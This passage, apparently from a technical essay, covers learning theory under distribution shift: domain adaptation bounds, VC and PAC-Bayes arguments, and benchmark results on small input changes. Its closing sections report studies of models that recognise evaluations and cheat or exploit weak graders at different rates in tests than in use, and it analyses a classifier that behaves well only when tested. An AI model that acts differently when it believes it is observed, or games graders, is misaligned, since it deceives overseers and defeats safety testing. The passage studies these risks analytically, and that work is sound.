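A learner that knew this map could label target inputs by their nearest source neighbours after projection. A learner that doesn't know the map can build a nearest-neighbour classifier from the source data for each candidate map, then keep the classifier that makes the fewest errors on n labelled target examples.

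The number of target labels needed depends on the distance dimension of the class of maps. Each map defines a classifier that takes four inputs and outputs whether the first two are at least as far apart as the last two after projection. The distance dimension is the VC dimension of these classifiers. It is the right measure here because nearest-neighbour predictions depend only on comparisons between distances.

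In the 2024 version of the paper, Bhattacharjee and colleagues bound the distance dimension by k log N for choices of k features and by N² for linear maps. If it is D, a number of labelled target examples of order

(D log(m + D) + log(1/δ))/ε²

is enough, provided that the source sample is large enough. The theorem does not say how large that is. For five features, the box argument above, with the same gap and weight ratio, gives 82 million source examples.

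When k = 5 and N = 10,000, each choice of features yields one classifier once the source sample is fixed, so the learner chooses from 8 · 10¹⁷ candidates. If one of them makes no target errors, the bound for finite classes requires only ln(8 · 10¹⁷/0.01)/0.05, or about 920, labelled target examples. The source examples determine the rule on the five features, so it can be far more complicated than a halfspace. For arbitrary linear maps, the saving in target labels may vanish, because N² is 100 million, while halfspaces on all the features have a VC dimension of only 10,001.

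### Which assumptions the data can check

Each of these assumptions has a part that the learner can test without target labels and a part that it cannot:

| Assumption | Testable with unlabelled target inputs | Testable only with target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Few relevant features | Whether the features that h uses have changed | Whether the true rule uses other features that have changed |
| Similar labels nearby | Whether target inputs have source inputs nearby | Whether those neighbours have the same labels |
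| Known transformations | Whether a transformation turns source inputs into target inputs | Whether it preserves the labels |
| Shared projection | Whether a projection brings target inputs close to source inputs | Whether inputs it brings together have the same best label |

For sparse rules, a learner could avoid the untestable part by requiring agreement on every set of 2k features. But a change in a single irrelevant pixel would then violate the condition, which would lose its main advantage over the HΔH-divergence. For nearest neighbours, the source labels show how often labels change between source inputs, but they contain no information about target inputs. The method does not use φ, which Urner needs only to analyse the method's error.

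Matching the source inputs to the target inputs is especially weak evidence that a transformation is correct. Montasser and colleagues cite a theorem by Brenier that, under mild conditions, every pair of source and target distributions has a transformation that turns the first into the second. That transformation may not preserve the labels. For example, turning a handwritten 6 upside down produces a plausible 9.

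Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the first two conditions are not enough for projections. If a map meets them but not the third, then for every learner there is a way of labelling the target that satisfies the overall assumption but on which the learner fails with some fixed probability, however large the sample. The square with source and target inputs in opposite pairs of quadrants is an example, because the horizontal and vertical coordinates both fit all the available data. A single labelled target input is enough to tell which coordinate is right.

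Target labels can also test the finished classifier directly, whatever assumption produced it. If it labels 90 fresh target examples correctly, we can be 99 percent confident that its target error is below 5 percent. The number of examples needed does not depend on the VC dimension, because the classifier was fixed before the test. Different assumptions may lead to different classifiers, say 1,000 of them. If one of them makes no target errors, 231 labelled target examples are enough to find, with the same confidence, one whose target error is at most 5 percent.

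## What the theory says about large neural networks

Many neural networks have more adjustable parameters than training examples. For such networks, bounds that depend on the VC dimension are usually too loose to limit the error, even when the source and target distributions are the same. Yet these networks often classify new inputs well.

### Why the bounds are empty

Aaronson and colleagues quote a textbook theorem about classifiers that combine t polynomial inequalities, each of degree at most ℓ in the parameters. The VC dimension d of such a class is at most

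2 · (number of parameters) · log₂(12tℓ),

which is at least seven times the number of parameters. This is only an upper limit, but experiments suggest that d really is large. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, replaced the labels of 50,000 photographs with random ones and trained a network with about 1.6 million parameters on them. The network learned all 50,000 random labels.

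The experiment used ten labels, but suppose the network does as well with two. By Sauer's lemma, a class that can produce more than half of all possible labellings of 50,000 inputs has a VC dimension of at least 25,000. With d = 25,000 and m = 50,000, the agnostic bound adds

√((4/m) · d ln(2em/d)) = 218 percent

to the training error, leaving out a negligible term for δ. No error can exceed 100 percent, so the bound excludes nothing. The added term stays above 100 percent until m is about 18 times d, and it falls to 10 percent only at about 100 million examples. Rademacher complexity doesn't help, because it measures how well a class fits random labels, and here it is close to its maximum.

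An upper bound of 218 percent is compatible with any error, including zero. The lower bounds don't predict failure either, because they show only that each learner does badly on some distribution. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on the true labels, it classified about 86 percent of new photographs correctly, compared with about 10 percent, the rate expected by chance, after training on random labels. The class, its VC dimension, the number of examples and the training error were the same both times, so no bound that uses only these quantities can explain the difference.

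A bound can do better if it takes into account which classifiers the learner prefers. Give each classifier h a prior probability π(h) before seeing any data. A classifier with error e fits all m examples with probability at most e^(−em). Setting this equal to δπ(h) and summing over all classifiers shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h that fits the sample satisfies

error of h ≤ (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ))/m.

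Suppose π(h) halves with each extra bit needed to describe h. A network that compresses to 5,000 bits and fits 50,000 examples then has error of at most 6.9 percent for δ = 0.01, however large d is. The bound is useful only if training finds classifiers with high prior probability, and even then it limits only the source error.

### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

Because the bounds are so uninformative for large networks, most knowledge of how these networks behave under shift comes from measurement. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many image classifiers on familiar data and on shifted data, such as wildlife photographs from new cameras. They converted each accuracy to a position on a bell curve and plotted the shifted positions against the familiar ones. For most shifts, the classifiers lay close to a straight line, whatever their architecture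 or training time. If every classifier's position drops by half a standard deviation, for example, an accuracy of 90 percent becomes 78 percent, and 99 percent becomes 97 percent. Some shifts did not follow the pattern, including one to tissue images from a new hospital.

Such a line lets a user predict a new classifier's target accuracy from its source accuracy. But fitting the line requires labelled target examples, and no theorem in the earlier sections implies that a new classifier will lie on it. The census experiment of Aaronson and colleagues is a counterexample, because weakening the penalty lowered accuracy in Texas by more than nine percentage points but hardly changed accuracy on new Californians.

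Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, studied much smaller changes to the input. They gave 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The tasks form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture but keep the logic. Each model tried every task six times. Kelly and colleagues calculated each model's accuracy on a single try and its probability of getting 16 tries all correct, with four tries on each task in a family.

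The table compares this probability with two simple predictions. One treats all 16 tries as independent. The other uses the measured consistency on each task but treats the four tasks as independent.

| Model | Single try | 16 independent tries | Four independent tasks | All 16 correct, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |
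| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 70% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 59% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on a single try but averaged 85.8 percent when all 16 tries had to be correct. In every task family, they were almost certain to get at least one of the 16 right. The measured all-correct rates are far above the prediction for independent tries, because a model tends to repeat its errors on the same task. For the strongest models, these rates are only slightly above the prediction for independent tasks, so failing one task is weak evidence that a model will fail its close variants.

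The small changes affected which inputs the models got wrong without lowering average accuracy, since originals and variants were about equally hard. A PAC guarantee allows this because it limits only the average error over a distribution. In one family of spatial reasoning tasks, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. The models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries and the other three tasks wrong in 11 of 324, for an average error of 20.6 percent over the family. For a user who meets only the hard variant, the weight ratio C is 1/4, so dividing the average error by C gives an upper bound of 82 percent. The actual error is 72 percent.

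Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the benchmark overstates how often models fail on everyday questions. Because the filter applied to both originals and variants, comparing them doesn't measure how much harder the altered questions are. The wrong answers are more direct evidence of a shift. In about 8 percent of them, the model answered the familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle with a changed condition. Giving the textbook answer and solving the riddle lead to the same answer on every unaltered riddle, just as the two rules for cats and dogs give the same answer on every picture with a red pixel.

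People are also poor judges of which inputs will be hard for a model. When people did the tasks themselves, they were most accurate on pictures and least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, while the models showed the reverse order. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the models' wrong answers. Extra reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 correct tries from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and algorithmic families, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision. The trained network is the same with or without the extra reasoning, so bounds based on d and m cannot explain the gain.

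### Evaluation and deployment as two distributions

Developers test a model's safety before release and infer from the results how it will behave in use. Here the source is the distribution of test inputs, and the target is the distribution of inputs after release. The two can differ noticeably. For example, OpenAI notes that developers often select test prompts for their difficulty.

Suppose a model has to choose between two actions, such as continuing a task or stopping at a warning, and let f(x) be the right action for input x. Let s be a function that is 0 on every test input and 1 on every input in deployment. Now consider a second classifier:

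f_s(x) = f(x) if s(x) = 0, and 1 − f(x) if s(x) = 1.

The two classifiers agree on every test input and disagree on every input in use, like the two rules for the photographs with a red pixel. If H contains both, the HΔH-divergence is again at its maximum, and more source data does not help distinguish them. Good behaviour in tests alone therefore gives no guarantee about behaviour in use.

Aaronson and colleagues point out that a neural network can represent the rule that depends on the pixel about as easily as the right rule for the photographs. Whether the network generalises therefore depends on which hypotheses the learning algorithm favours "as defaults".

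Tests become informative when s mistakes test inputs for deployment. If s does so on a fraction a of test inputs, f_s misbehaves on those inputs, and m tests all miss the misbehavior with probability (1 − a)^m. For a = 1 percent, 459 tests expose f_s with probability 99 percent. For a = 0.01 percent, the same probability takes 46,050 tests. Making tests more realistic increases a. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation does this by having a new model continue real conversations from a recent deployment, though these conversations may still differ from those that users will have with the new model.

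If a model flags some inputs as likely tests, those flags may also separate tests from use. Suppose the model flags 90 percent of tests but only 10 percent of real tasks. A classifier that reversed f on every unflagged input would disagree with f on 10 percent of tests and 90 percent of real tasks, so half the divergence would be at least 80 percent. If the model flagged the same share of both, the flags would not separate them.

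Developers can also monitor models in use, typically by having one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before their release, and these tests indicate that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

### Whether models behave differently in tests

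A model can recognise that it is being tested and still behave as it would elsewhere. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes this awareness from its effect on behaviour and argues that Anthropic does little to estimate that effect for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness has influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

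In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models an obvious opportunity to cheat in a test environment, with and without a sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the sentence reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, but reduced the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 percent. On a whole benchmark of such environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. Outside the benchmark, the two seemed to exploit weak graders about equally often, so Fable 5.2's apparent advantage in honesty did not carry over. peralice calls the results very tentative, and the comparison with and without the sentence covers a single environment.

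Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six succeeded less often in evaluations than in comparable production situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the evaluation was testing. Telling the models they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

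The two results may be compatible, because peralice's sentence mentioned agent behaviour, which also hinted at the objective. In both cases, behaviour depends on a feature of the input that can differ between tests and use, so test scores can be too high or too low.

Hsu and Arnesen could measure the gap because they had examples from the target distribution. Measuring rare failures takes many such examples. To be 99 percent confident that a model fails in fewer than one in 100,000 real decisions, reviewers would have to check about 460,000 real decisions and find no failures. They can do this only after the model is in use.

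### What tests cannot rule out and what training produces

Tests cannot rule out a classifier like f_s, but it does not follow that training produces one. A class that can fit random labels also contains classifiers that fit the true labels and fail on every new photograph, yet the network Zhang and colleagues trained was not one of them. A preference for sparse rules would favour f over f_s, because f does not depend on s. How strong this preference is in a large network is an empirical question. A network that already recognises tests for some other reason may need to learn little more to compute f_s.

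Suppose a training process produces f with probability 90 percent, f_s with probability 1 percent, and a classifier that fails the tests with probability 9 percent. If the model passes every test, the probability that it is f_s is 1/91, or about 1.1 percent. Testing has reduced the probability that the model is not f from 10 percent to about 1.1 percent, but f remains 90 times as probable as f_s because both pass every test. If the process had been equally likely to produce f and f_s, a model that passed would have a 50 percent probability of being f_s.

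Evidence about which of the two the training process favours therefore provides information that more tests of the same kind cannot. Researchers could collect it by repeating the training process and observing how each resulting model behaves in use. If 90 independent runs produce no reversal, they can be 99 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of runs would produce one. Lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 459 runs without a reversal, which would be very expensive for a large model. Models may also share weaknesses, as the 15 that failed on the same spatial variant did, so similar runs can provide less evidence than their number suggests.

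Examining the network's internal workings could provide stronger evidence. If researchers could show that its choices depend only on features with the same joint distribution in tests and in use, the argument for sparse rules would apply, and its error in use would equal its error in tests. The evidence on Mythos 5.2 does not support the claim that its choices are independent of whether it thinks it is being tested. cheema cites a review in which an investigator used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of behavioural audits. In 43 percent of them, internal signals connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. The figure does not show whether the choices became better or worse.

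In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely in its models. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training processes, an analysis of the training it actually used, and an alignment assessment. It rates such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely" based on either the experiments or the analysis of its training alone. Among other limitations, it notes that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes, and that their propensities might change suddenly with scale. Such a change would be another distribution shift, with the models already trained as the source and the next, larger model as the target.
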